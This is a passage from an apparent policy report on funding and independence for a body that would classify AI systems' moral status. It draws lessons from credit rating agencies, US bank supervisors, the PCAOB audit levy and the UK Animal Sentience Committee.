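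Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that agencies paid by issuers came to predict default better and earlier than agencies paid by investors. Companies they rated more optimistically also later earned higher profits. The paper's proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to private information.

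These findings are compatible, because an agency with better information could rank borrowers more accurately and still be slightly generous to those who pay it most. Better information alone does not easily explain the pattern in S&P's increases, unless S&P also learned more about the issuers that paid more. An AI developer likewise has information that an assessor needs, and might share more of it with an assessor it had hired. A status body could avoid this trade-off between information and leniency if the law gave it access to developers' systems and records regardless of who paid for the assessment.

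### Does reputation keep rating agencies honest?

Credit rating agencies have long argued that they can't be lenient, because nobody would value their ratings if borrowers with good grades kept defaulting. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* summarises a study of 537 companies between 2003 and 2015 that supports this argument. Agencies were much less likely to misjudge high-risk companies that later went bankrupt. They assigned their best analysts to such companies and looked beyond their models' predictions. The study focused on risky companies because errors there are conspicuous. Its results suggest that reputation discourages leniency where errors are likely to be noticed, but they are weaker evidence about cases where a generous rating might never attract attention.

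It seems common for rating agencies to be generous in less conspicuous cases. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. Disney had such a loan for $2.25 billion in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have raised its interest payments, but a further downgrade to A- would have raised them by up to $225,000 a year. If agencies judged only the risk of default, the size of that increase should not have affected their decisions.

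Rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would have cost it more. An increase of one standard deviation in that cost lowered the likelihood of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or 26 per cent of the average. The effect was stronger for clients who could bring the agency more business. It also appeared after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles from the agencies. The pattern stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016, although S&P and Moody's had promised the US government better ratings when they settled cases over their part in the 2008 financial crisis.

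Herpfer and Maturana find that the well-informed banks that made these loans protected themselves by charging more where a downgrade would be costly. The banks were also more likely to sell such loans to other investors, who didn't demand the same compensation. AI systems with a low classification would be in a worse position than the least informed investor, because they could neither charge for the risk of a lenient assessment nor refuse to bear it.

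An assessor has a stronger conflict of interest when it also does other business with the firms it assesses. Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money & Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. American law severely restricts what else a financial auditor may sell to the companies it audits. In their open letter, the AI evaluators ask for a similar rule, which Anthropic's agreement with Accenture would break.

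Charging investors again would not clearly solve the problem. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors who already own a bond also want its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters favour the positions of the investors who pay them, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces this bias. If animal-welfare charities or businesses that use AI paid for status assessments, the pressure on assessors would be different but not necessarily weaker.

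### The American plan to assign rating agencies

Before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies gave excellent grades to securities built from risky mortgages. In May 2010 the US Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers of such "structured" securities from choosing the agency that gave the first rating. A board would have assigned the work instead. According to MPR News' *Franken wants board to monitor credit ratings firms* (2013), the plan would have directed more business to the agencies with the most accurate ratings. *No Franken-scare for Moody's* (Barr, 2010) reported that investors doubted the plan would do the agencies further financial damage.

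Two analysts objected to the amendment in International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*. One doubted that the government should decide who may act as a rating agency, and the other said that agencies would copy one another no matter who assigned the work. GlobalCapital's *Industry Gears Up Opposition To Franken Amendment* reports that the industry also campaigned against the plan.

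Congress weakened the proposal before it became law. The final act told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to study the idea first. After that, the U.S. Code (2010) required the SEC to adopt the Senate's system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public better. But as the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Sens. Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform* (2013) explains, the SEC had to make a rule only if it judged one necessary to protect investors and the public. The SEC could therefore leave the old system in place without rejecting the new one.

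The study, published in December 2012, set out three options, according to the law firm Orrick: an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme for rating structured securities, and new ways of paying agencies to encourage accuracy. SEC staff wanted more research before the agency decided, according to *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2012). The next step was a discussion in May 2013 with more than 25 experts, including people from the rating agencies (Carrier Management, 2013). That July, a senator complained in a speech that the SEC "still has not proposed meaningful reforms" (Congressional Record, 2013).

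The SEC relied instead on disclosure and internal controls and favoured no particular business model, according to Kane (2020), then an SEC official. The law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The market stayed concentrated, and in March 2024 the three largest of the ten registered agencies took 91 per cent of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

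The proposal probably failed because Congress left the decision to an agency that could put it off indefinitely, and the companies that would lose from the proposal had a strong incentive to encourage delay. A law creating a status body should therefore include the assignment rule itself and the date it takes effect. Such a rule would be easier to pass before any assessor has built a large business that depends on firms choosing it.

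### Consciousness assessments have no defaults

Franken's board could have rewarded accurate agencies because bonds eventually default or pay out. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat a pollution measurement within days. No similar check would expose a wrong decision about an AI system's consciousness, since the system may keep working normally whether or not it is conscious.

A simple calculation shows why this makes the source of an assessor's income more important. Suppose that leniency brings an assessor a gain *G*, such as repeat business. Exposure would cost it a loss *L*, and the probability of exposure is *p*. An assessor that cares only about money will be lenient when:

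*G* > *p* × *L*

If an assessor gains $100,000 from leniency (*G*) and would lose $1 million if exposed (*L*), leniency pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. If the chance were 0.05 per cent, even a loss of $100 million would not deter it, because the expected cost would be only $50,000. Heavier penalties do little when exposure is this unlikely. Removing the gain still works, and assigning assessors at random for a fixed fee removes most of it.

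Many assessors would be honest even when leniency paid, but developers could still choose among them. Economists call this "rating shopping" in the credit market, where a borrower approaches several agencies and hires the one whose honest opinion is most favourable. Opinions about AI consciousness vary far more than opinions about a company's debts. Suppose three honest assessors would score a system at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the consciousness scale from the first section. A developer that wanted to avoid duties would hire the first, while one that wanted to market its product as a companion with feelings might hire the third.

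Random assignment would remove this bias on average, but each classification would then depend heavily on which assessor was drawn. A panel of all three assessors that used the middle score would give 0.5 every time, at about three times the cost. The extra cost may be worthwhile for the few systems near a threshold.

Gujarat's rechecks would not transfer well to assessments of AI moral status. If a second team used the same faulty test, it would reach the same wrong answer and make the first team look perfectly accurate. A bonus for matching the second team could make things worse by penalizing assessors who notice the fault. If the true score were 0.7 and the usual test gave 0.3, an assessor who correctly reported 0.7 would fall in the lowest pay band. A status body should therefore not pay bonuses for agreement, though it has good reason to investigate large disagreements.

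A status body can still check whether assessors did the work. The worst auditors in Gujarat seem to have reported measurements they never took, and a status body could catch that kind of fraud by requiring complete test records and rerunning a sample of the tests. SEC examiners have found similar faults in rating agencies without waiting for a default. Partnoy (2017) describes a case in which senior staff overrode a rating committee against the agency's own rules. The SEC did not name the agency, so investors could not hold the lapse against it. A status body's inspectors should publish the names of assessors they find at fault.

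A body can detect favouritism without knowing the right answer. Jiang and his co-authors could see that S&P's ratings moved relative to Moody's when the payer changed, without knowing what rating any bond deserved. A status body could send the same system to two groups of assessors, tell only one group which developer had built it, and compare the scores. A consistent gap would reveal bias towards or against that developer. The method would miss any bias that both groups shared, such as a general reluctance to burden the industry, and it would need many assessments. Even 473 plants were too few to separate the effects of the Gujarat reform's parts, and a status body might assess only a few dozen systems a year.

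If researchers eventually agreed on a test for consciousness, they could apply it to stored copies of earlier models and might find that assessors had misclassified some of them. That is a reason to keep the copies and the records, but it would do little to discipline assessors today, because the discovery might come decades later, after they had retired, and might show that most of the profession had made the same mistake.

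Successful appeals would mostly lower classifications, even if assessors at first set them too high and too low equally often. A developer that thought a classification too high would know at once what it would cost and could afford experts and lawyers to contest it, but a system classified too low could not bring a case. A status body could offset this by funding an advocate to argue for a higher classification in disputed cases, with a budget that developers could not cut.

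## Compulsory levies: bank supervisors and the US audit regulator

Factories in Gujarat and companies that issued bonds could choose who assessed them and switch the next time. A compulsory levy removes that choice, but it gives weak protection if firms can easily leave the body that charges it. American banks could change supervisors and pay the new one instead. A large company listed on the US stock market can avoid its share of the audit regulator's costs only by giving up its listing.

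### How banks pay their supervisors

A bank in the United States needs a charter, and the kind of charter determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks, and each state also charters banks. Until 2011, lenders could instead get a thrift charter from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989. The OTS supervised thrifts, which must hold most of their assets in mortgages.

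These supervisors get most of their funding from the banks they supervise. According to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, OTS charged each thrift twice a year, based on its size, condition and complexity. The OCC's assessments also rise with a bank's assets. A bank must pay for as long as it holds its charter, so these charges are levies rather than user fees.

A bank that converts to another charter stops paying its old supervisor. Suppose a supervisor spends $200 million a year and its largest bank pays $30 million of that. If the bank converts, the supervisor loses 15 per cent of its income but still needs most of its offices, computers and specialists, because they serve all its banks. It could raise its rates to fill the gap, but that would give the remaining banks a reason to convert too.

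*Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, argues that OTS and the OCC came to see banks as customers and avoided any action that might lead a bank to switch charters. In testimony to the Senate banking committee, McCoy (2009) criticised lenders' ability to shop for the most permissive law and proposed uniform federal standards for consumer credit.

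### Countrywide and Washington Mutual

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed supervisor shortly before the financial crisis. In March 2007 OTS approved its switch from a national bank charter to a thrift charter (Inside Mortgage Finance, *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete*, 2007). According to HousingWire, OTS required less capital than Countrywide's previous supervisors did. Those supervisors had also made the company record a charge immediately whenever it eased the terms of a loan, but OTS would not if Countrywide could convince it that the collateral was still strong. The looser rule on charges was valuable to Countrywide because it eased the terms of about 2,000 loans in June, roughly double the monthly figure of a year earlier.

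Countrywide may also have switched for ordinary commercial reasons, since mortgages were its main business and thrifts exist to make them. Either way, the switch put the company under looser rules and gave OTS another large fee payer.

The largest payer of fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was Washington Mutual, a thrift with $300 billion in assets. Its fees covered 12 to 15 per cent of the OTS budget, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010), from a Senate hearing on the failure of bank supervision. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, a summary of the inquiry's final report, puts the fees at at least $30 million a year.

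OTS knew for years that WaMu was lending badly. Between 2003 and 2008, high-risk loans grew from a third of the bank's new home loans to three-quarters. Each year from 2004, OTS examiners criticised how the bank vetted loans, and each year WaMu promised to do better. In 2004 they found that WaMu paid loan officers for volume and speed but not for quality. OTS closed the matter when WaMu promised a new pay scheme, then found in 2005 that nothing had changed and asked again. WaMu still had not fixed the problem in 2008. OTS took its first formal enforcement action on 7 September 2008 and closed the bank 18 days later.

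OTS was much firmer with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured WaMu's deposits. WaMu was so large that its failure might have emptied the FDIC's insurance fund, which held about $45 billion. In 2006 OTS shut FDIC staff out of its examinations of banks with good ratings, including WaMu. It also denied the FDIC's examiner access to WaMu's data and refused requests to review loan files. Both agencies acted as their financial incentives would predict, since the FDIC stood to lose money if WaMu failed and OTS if WaMu left.

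That doesn't prove the fees caused OTS's leniency. The best-known evidence that they did is a 2007 email in which OTS's director, John Reich, called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent". Levin says only that the fees "may be" part of the explanation. The OTS examiner in charge of WaMu gave a different reason in 2005, writing that it was hard to justify doing more than nagging a bank that was not losing money. IndyMac, a smaller thrift under OTS, failed two months before WaMu, so OTS's weak supervision was not confined to its biggest payer.

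The fee probably mattered little to WaMu, since $30 million was about 0.01 per cent of its assets. The rules mattered far more. WaMu calculated that complying with new federal guidance on risky mortgages would cut its lending by 33 per cent, and OTS gave its thrifts longer to comply than other supervisors gave their banks. Firms in this position would change supervisor to get softer rules rather than a lower fee. The levy makes the problem worse because the supervisor loses income when they leave.

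### Did banks that paid more get softer treatment?

Comparing how supervisors treat large and small banks would not show whether fees make supervisors lenient. Large banks pay more in fees, but they also have more lobbyists and more complicated businesses, and a supervisor may fear that harsh action against one would start a panic.

Kisin and Manela's (2014) working paper, *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, got around this problem by using kinks in the fee schedules, which are sizes at which the charge for each further dollar of assets changes. Suppose banks pay $100 for each $1 million of assets up to $1 billion, and $60 for each $1 million above that. A bank's political influence and complexity presumably grow with its size, but there is no reason to expect either to start growing more slowly at exactly $1 billion. If supervisors are more lenient with banks that pay more, leniency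 should therefore increase more slowly with size above the kink than below it. If fees make no difference, the rate of increase should not change at the kink.

Kisin and Manela concluded that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid higher fees. Their design is better suited to the question than the WaMu case because it separates the effect of the fee from most other effects of a bank's size. However, it is most informative about banks close to a kink in the fee schedule, and it provides little evidence about how a supervisor treats one very large bank that supplies an eighth of its income.

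*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. The law fixes the intervals, so neither the banks nor the supervisors can choose who comes next. The paper found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that state supervisors undid some of this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse assets and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors, which suggests that the tougher examiners made them admit to bad loans and hold more capital against losses.

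The study cannot isolate the effect of fees on the gap from the effect of other differences between state and federal supervisors. State supervisors generally charge the banks they charter and lose that income if a bank switches to a national charter, while the federal agencies in the rotation did not depend on examination fees from those banks. But a bank normally keeps paying its state supervisor whoever carries out the next examination, so the rotation changes the examiner without changing the fee. State and federal supervisors also differ in their resources and in how much they worry about the local economy.

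In a 2012 draft of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences to regulatory capture and to the characteristics of supervisory staff. In the published version, they put more weight on local economic conditions and resources, and found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient out of self-interest, such as the hope of a job at a bank.

The result still matters for levies, because if two supervisors apply the same rules to a bank and rate it differently, the bank can gain from choosing between them. Congress removed one option when it abolished the OTS and gave most of its work to the OCC, but banks can still move between national and state charters.

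### The audit regulator's levy

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit companies on the US stock market. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The board registers these firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines those that fall short.

Audit firms pay the board registration and annual fees, but most of its money comes from the companies they audit, as PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* explains. Each year the board works out what it needs, subtracts the audit firms' fees and charges the rest to listed companies, investment funds and brokers. A listed company's share depends on its stock-market value:

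Company's bill = total charge to companies and funds × (company's market value ÷ combined market value of all payers)

Companies and funds pay $280.3 million of the $306 million levy for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. If the payers' combined value were $60 trillion, a company worth $100 billion would owe about $467,000. An investment fund of the same size would owe a tenth of that, because the formula counts only 10 per cent of a fund's value. Companies worth $75 million or less and funds worth $500 million or less generally pay nothing.

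Companies must pay the board's bill within 30 days, after which interest runs at 6 per cent a year. PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company has an overdue bill. A listed company needs that opinion, so refusing to pay would cost it far more than the levy. A company can challenge its bill within 60 days, and its auditor may sign while the challenge is pending. A status body could similarly require developers to pay before it issues the certificate they need to sell a system.

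This levy has two advantages over the one that funded OTS. First, the audit firms under inspection supply little of the money, so a firm that resents a critical report cannot do much damage to the board's income. The companies that supply most of it may prefer cheap, undemanding audits, but most of them lose nothing when an inspection embarrasses their auditor. Second, the levy ultimately falls on those companies' shareholders, whom the audits are meant to protect. A status body could not copy this arrangement exactly, because the AI systems it protected could not pay, but it could charge businesses that use AI as well as developers.

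The board's other advantage is that, like the FDA, it fixes the total before dividing it, so when one company leaves, the others make up the difference. If the supervisor with a $200 million budget used this method and lost a bank that paid $30 million, its income would stay the same and everyone else's bill would rise by about 18 per cent. That works with thousands of payers, but with five large AI developers, a single departure could raise the others' bills enough to make them think about leaving too.

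The SEC, the US market regulator, must approve both the board's budget and its levy. The 2026 budget took ten months to settle, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The board described its plans in March 2025, the SEC replied with guidance, and the board submitted a preliminary budget. The SEC's staff examined it and responded in November, the board adopted a final version in December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

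Federal spending limits also apply to the board, although its money does not come from the Treasury. The board held back $22.8 million in 2025 under the Budget Control Act of 2011, and it has to hold back another $20.6 million, or 5.7 per cent of its budget, in 2026. It could use the 2025 money in 2026, so the limits delay its spending more than they cut it. A status body under the same limits could still run short in its first year if it planned to spend its whole levy.

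### The attempt to abolish the audit board

None of these arrangements protected the board from Congress. On 30 April 2025, a US House committee approved a plan to close it and give its work to the SEC within a year. The plan became part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed the House 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025).

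Eliminating the PCAOB would also have ended its levy, as Ho (2025) pointed out in *Former Regulators, Academics Say Provision to Eliminate PCAOB Violates Byrd Rule*. Supporters presented the move as a way to save public money. Opponents argued in the *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) that the saving was an illusion created by the Congressional Budget Office's method, which in effect discounts federal revenue but not an equal sum in privately assessed fees.

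The board survived because of a procedural rule. The Senate can pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule bars measures that are not really about the budget from those bills. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the plan broke this rule. The plan would then have needed 60 votes, which Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies into Byrd Rule Wall in Senate* (2025) judged almost certainly out of reach, and the Senate dropped it. For more than twenty years a levy had spared the board from competing for public money each year, but it could not protect the board from a bill that would have repealed the levy itself.

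The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC later chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from the audit firm EY, as the new chair and named three new members (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). One of the three, Kyle Hauptman, took office in August 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*).

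The money shrank at the same time:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7m | $362.1m | $350m, subject to SEC approval |
| Levy | $374.9m | $306m | Not yet reported |

The 2025 figures come from Bramwell (2024), *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*, and the 2027 budget comes from Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. If the SEC approves the 2027 budget, the PCAOB's budget will have fallen by 12 per cent in two years. The levy fell by 18 per cent in 2026, which saved the payers $69 million.

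The 2026 budget also cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and other members' pay by 42 per cent. Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, welcomed the cuts and wrote that the levy "functions as a tax" on companies and brokers. Atkins had voted against a budget in 2007 because of the board's salaries. In a statement published by the PCAOB, one board member pointed out that the law makes staff pay comparable to pay for similar private-sector work, and called this essential to the board's effectiveness.

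The case for some restraint was reasonable. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025) reports that the board's budget had risen by about 40 per cent in the years to 2025, and that the board was spending about 6 per cent less than its budget allowed. It also reports worries that the board would struggle to keep its staff. A body that can compel thousands of companies to pay needs someone other than those companies to check its costs.

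The board's policies changed too. In June 2026 it proposed to drop some of the quality-control rules it had adopted in 2024, including one that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality-control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. Not every change favours audit firms. In the strategy it adopted in November, the board promises to detect poor audits faster and to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes financial harm. New administrations usually replace board members, and experience at an audit firm is useful for judging audits. But the firms the board inspects got some relief even though they neither provided most of its funding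 nor withheld any money.

The SEC could change the board this quickly because it both appoints the members and approves the budget. A legislature could divide those powers for a status body, for example by having one institution appoint the members and another approve the levy. It could also set a minimum levy in law and link it to prices, so that the approving institution could limit budget growth but not leave the body without enough money to do its work. The fixed total for tobacco fees shows why the link matters. A later legislature could repeal these rules, but it would have to do so openly.

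### Developers who move abroad

A company owes the audit levy because its shares trade in the United States, wherever it has its headquarters. A Canadian company whose shares trade in both countries generally pays on the whole class of shares, including those held in Canada. To avoid a year's charge, a company has to leave the US market before the date on which the board calculates that year's bills. Few companies would give up American investors to save a few hundred thousand dollars.

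A status body could likewise charge developers on revenue from customers in its jurisdiction, so a company that moved its headquarters from California to Singapore would owe as much as before. It could also make developers pay for two or three years after leaving the market, which would give the body time to cut costs or find other payers. A large economy could impose such a levy more safely than a small one, because a developer might abandon a small market to avoid the duties that came with a high classification. A levy on sales would raise nothing from a developer that made its models free to download.

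The body would find it easier to keep collecting the levy than to keep the systems within its jurisdiction. Like WaMu, a developer would probably care more about the rules than about the size of the levy. If the law forbade it to delete a Tier 4 system, it could run the system in a country with no such law and sell only the results. It would still pay the levy, but the body's assessors would have no right to enter the data centre.

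A country can also use access to its market to obtain access for inspectors. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the United States can ban trading in a foreign company's shares if the audit board cannot inspect its auditor. China had long kept the board's inspectors out, but it let them in in 2022. A country with a large market could refuse to let a developer sell AI services unless assessors could examine the systems behind them, wherever those systems ran. The country would have to be willing to lose the service if the developer refused, and its businesses and consumers would notice that loss much sooner than a lenient classification.

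Assessors could also compete inside one country. If several American states set up status bodies, each with its own levy, a developer might choose among them as Countrywide chose OTS. A levy on sales in each state would prevent this only if every state insisted on its own classification. If states instead accepted one another's classifications, to spare developers repeated assessments, a developer could apply to the most lenient body, which would gain work and influence. A single national body would avoid the problem. Otherwise, the states could jointly collect one levy and divide it by a fixed formula, so that no body gained or lost money when a developer switched.

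## Two UK bodies that deal with animals and embryos

Two British bodies work closer to the question of whether something matters morally for its own sake than bank supervisors and audit inspectors, who never have to decide it. The taxpayer-funded Animal Sentience Committee checks whether government policy takes account of animals' welfare. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which gets most of its income from fertility clinics, licenses fertility treatment and research on human embryos. In both fields, politicians decide the basic question of moral status themselves. Ministers can change the list of animals that the committee may consider, and Parliament decides how long a scientist may keep an embryo alive.

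### The Animal Sentience Committee

Under the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, the environment secretary must establish and maintain the Animal Sentience Committee, and appoints its members and sets their terms. The committee examines whether ministers in any central government department have paid "all due regard" to the harm a policy might do to sentient animals. It can publish a report with recommendations. The government must reply to Parliament within three months but does not have to follow the recommendations.

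The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 lists the animals it covers, and the environment secretary can add to the list by regulation. The Animal Sentience Committee does not decide which animals are sentient, and describes its subject as the welfare of sentient animals rather than the definition of sentience.

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) staffs the Animal Sentience Committee and issued its *Terms of Reference* (2023). Defra does not expect the committee's total spending to exceed £500,000 a year, and actual spending may be well below that. Members receive £300 a day and the chair £500, for roughly 15 to 20 days' work a year. If the chair and all five members worked 20 days, their fees would come to £40,000, or 8 per cent of the maximum. Most of the rest would presumably pay for the secretariat.

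The committee depends on Defra for staff as well as money. Defra's officials run its recruitment, publish its reports and monitor its spending. Members can be paid for research or drafting between meetings only if the secretariat agrees and the money fits "within available budgets". Defra could therefore slow down an inquiry it disliked without editing the report.

But Defra has no formal control over the committee's conclusions. The committee chooses which policies to examine, and nobody outside it approves its reports. The Act also gives it some financial protection, since the duty to "maintain" the committee means taking reasonable steps to see that it has the resources its work requires, according to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*. A court could easily tell if a minister had failed to set up a committee, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a committee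 with three officials needed six.

According to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, *Animal Sentience Committee* (Harrison, 2023), the environment secretary appointed the committee's chair, Michael Seals, in September 2022 but did not appoint the other five members until May 2023, almost 13 months after the Act became law. By April 2026 the committee had published ten reports and seven letters, on subjects including glue traps, lead ammunition, XL Bully dogs and the Online Safety Act. If it had spent the full £500,000 in each of the three years from May 2023, each document would have cost about £88,000.

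In November 2026 the committee found that Defra had paid due regard to animal welfare in its policies on deer and grey squirrels, although it wanted a review of shooters' competence, according to ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026). Defra funds the committee, so the favourable finding could reflect dependence, but a fair committee would also have reached it if Defra had done its job properly. One case isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. The committee has also criticised gaps in animal welfare law, including in laws that Defra is responsible for.

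### What Parliament heard about independence and money

MPs and their witnesses anticipated most of these problems while the Act was still a bill. The lawyer Mike Radford told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee in July 2021 that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, should host the new committee (*Oral evidence*, 2021). He argued that Defra would have a conflict of interest as host because it would be one of the main departments under examination, and that other departments might resent a Defra committee looking into their affairs.

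Nick Palmer, who ran the British branch of the charity Compassion in World Farming, preferred Defra because it was already responsible for animal welfare. He expected the Cabinet Office to treat the committee as one more task to tick off. He also thought a fully independent committee would amount to a "Government-funded NGO" with less influence on ministers.

The same choice would arise for a status body. A ministry that promotes the AI industry would have a conflict of interest, but one with no interest in AI might neglect the body. The conflict of interest, which is Radford's concern, seems more serious, because a law can guarantee the body a minimum budget but cannot easily stop a ministry from favouring an industry it exists to promote.

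Ministers gave no figure for the committee's cost. In a later session that September, recorded in the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), Defra's head of animal welfare, Marc Casale, said his team's budget would pay for the secretariat. The MPs' chair, Neil Parish, warned that a government could keep the committee in check by being "too mean" with staff and money. He said several public bodies, including the conservation agency Natural England, perhaps no longer had their own press officers. Lord Benyon, the minister, promised to resource the committee properly and pointed out that the bill required it.

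England's environment secretary appointed a part-time chair and five members, a smaller body than some experts had wanted. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Steven McCulloch* asked for a full-time chair and 15 to 20 expert members, and ideally for a parliamentary body to choose the chair. By comparison, the Dutch council on animal affairs had about 40 experts and nine support staff, and Scotland's commission had 12 members. In January 2022, MPs doubted that a post of 15 to 20 days a year would attract strong candidates, according to MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site.

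Opponents of the committee also complained about its funding. The Countryside Alliance, which campaigns for hunting, shooting and other rural pursuits, called it "a creature of government" that would need "huge resources" to cover every area of policy in its *Briefing Note Animal Welfare Sentience Bill* (2022). The Alliance had earlier warned that the committee could become a "Trojan horse" for attacks on farming and wildlife management.

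Some peers supported amendments that would have let Parliament set the committee's budget, membership and terms of reference. The same amendments would have let the environment secretary veto its programme of work, which would have limited its protection from a hostile minister. One supporter, whose speech Parallel Parliament (2021) reproduces, hoped the amendments would help to keep animal rights campaigners off the committee.

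### How octopuses and crabs came under the Act

The bill originally covered only vertebrates (animals with a backbone). Defra had meanwhile invited bids for a scientific review of cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. The London School of Economics won the contract, and a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch finished the review in December 2020. The House of Lords added both groups to the bill about a year later, according to the Countryside Alliance's *Third Reading Brief* (2021), and the bill became law in April 2022.

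Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so the review relied on indirect signs. Lord Benyon said it applied eight criteria to ten kinds of animal. Birch told MPs that some such criteria concern anatomy, such as whether an animal has nociceptors (nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli) and whether these connect to brain regions that combine information. Others concern behaviour, such as whether an injured animal avoids the place where it was hurt but stops avoiding it after a local anaesthetic. It is stronger evidence if the animal learns to prefer a place where it can get pain relief.

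The evidence was very strong for octopuses but thin for some decapods that few scientists had studied, such as the shrimps sold as king prawns. Birch recommended giving these shrimps the benefit of the doubt, since the law had never required separate evidence for every species of vertebrate. He did not want to extend protection to all crustaceans. A status body could likewise save money by classifying families of AI systems together. But companies can redesign AI systems far faster than species evolve, so the body would need to check that new models still resembled the ones it had tested.

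Two of Birch's other arguments apply to the tier scheme in the first section. He told MPs that there would be no principled way to place animals on a single scale, with one sentient "to degree 8" and another to degree 7. If he is right, a consciousness score from 0 to 1 would look more exact than the science allows. He also advised against writing scientific criteria into law, because the criteria Britain used in 1993 were no longer the best ones. A legislature could therefore set each tier's duties in law but leave the tests to scientists, who could revise them without a new bill.

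Defra paid for this review with public money, though its witnesses did not tell MPs the price. The research team had a single contract, so Defra could not punish it by cutting its future funding, but it could decline to hire the team again. Defra also controlled publication. The report was still unpublished in September 2021, nine months after it was finished, and Lord Benyon said it had first needed peer review. That is reasonable, but a government could use a similar delay to keep an awkward finding out of a debate. A status body's contracts should let researchers publish by a fixed date whether or not the funder agrees.

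### Recognition without much protection

The review changed the law, but the change imposed no duties on people who catch, cook or experiment on these animals. It allowed the Animal Sentience Committee to report on policies that affect them, and it required ministers to answer. Other laws contain the practical protections:

| Law | What it does | Octopuses and squid | Crabs and lobsters |
|---|---|---|---|
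| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Lets the committee examine government policy | Included | Included |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Forbids cruelty and requires owners to provide care | Excluded | Excluded |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Requires licences for harmful experiments | Included | Excluded |

A British scientist can therefore carry out a painful experiment on a lobster without a licence or an ethical review, as Meredith and Hawkins (2026) point out in an opinion for the Animal Sentience Committee. They also write that the rules on humane killing leave out both groups. In *Breaking News*, Veit (2026) reproduces an open letter from 126 academics and professionals who think those rules do cover decapods. Meredith and Hawkins and the 126 signatories agree that the other laws do not yet match the 2022 Act.

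Ministers could have closed one of these gaps without a new Act, because the 2006 Act lets them extend its protection to invertebrates by regulation. They had never used that power when MPs asked about it in 2021, and the exclusion remains. Casale told the MPs that doing so would be "a much bigger issue", because the 2006 Act protects animals directly and the government would have to consider the consequences for people who keep them. The committee can do little about this on its own. It sent its 2026 opinion as a letter, not a formal report, so no minister had to reply. In November, a separate advisory body, the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), still listed its review of decapod welfare among projects to start later.

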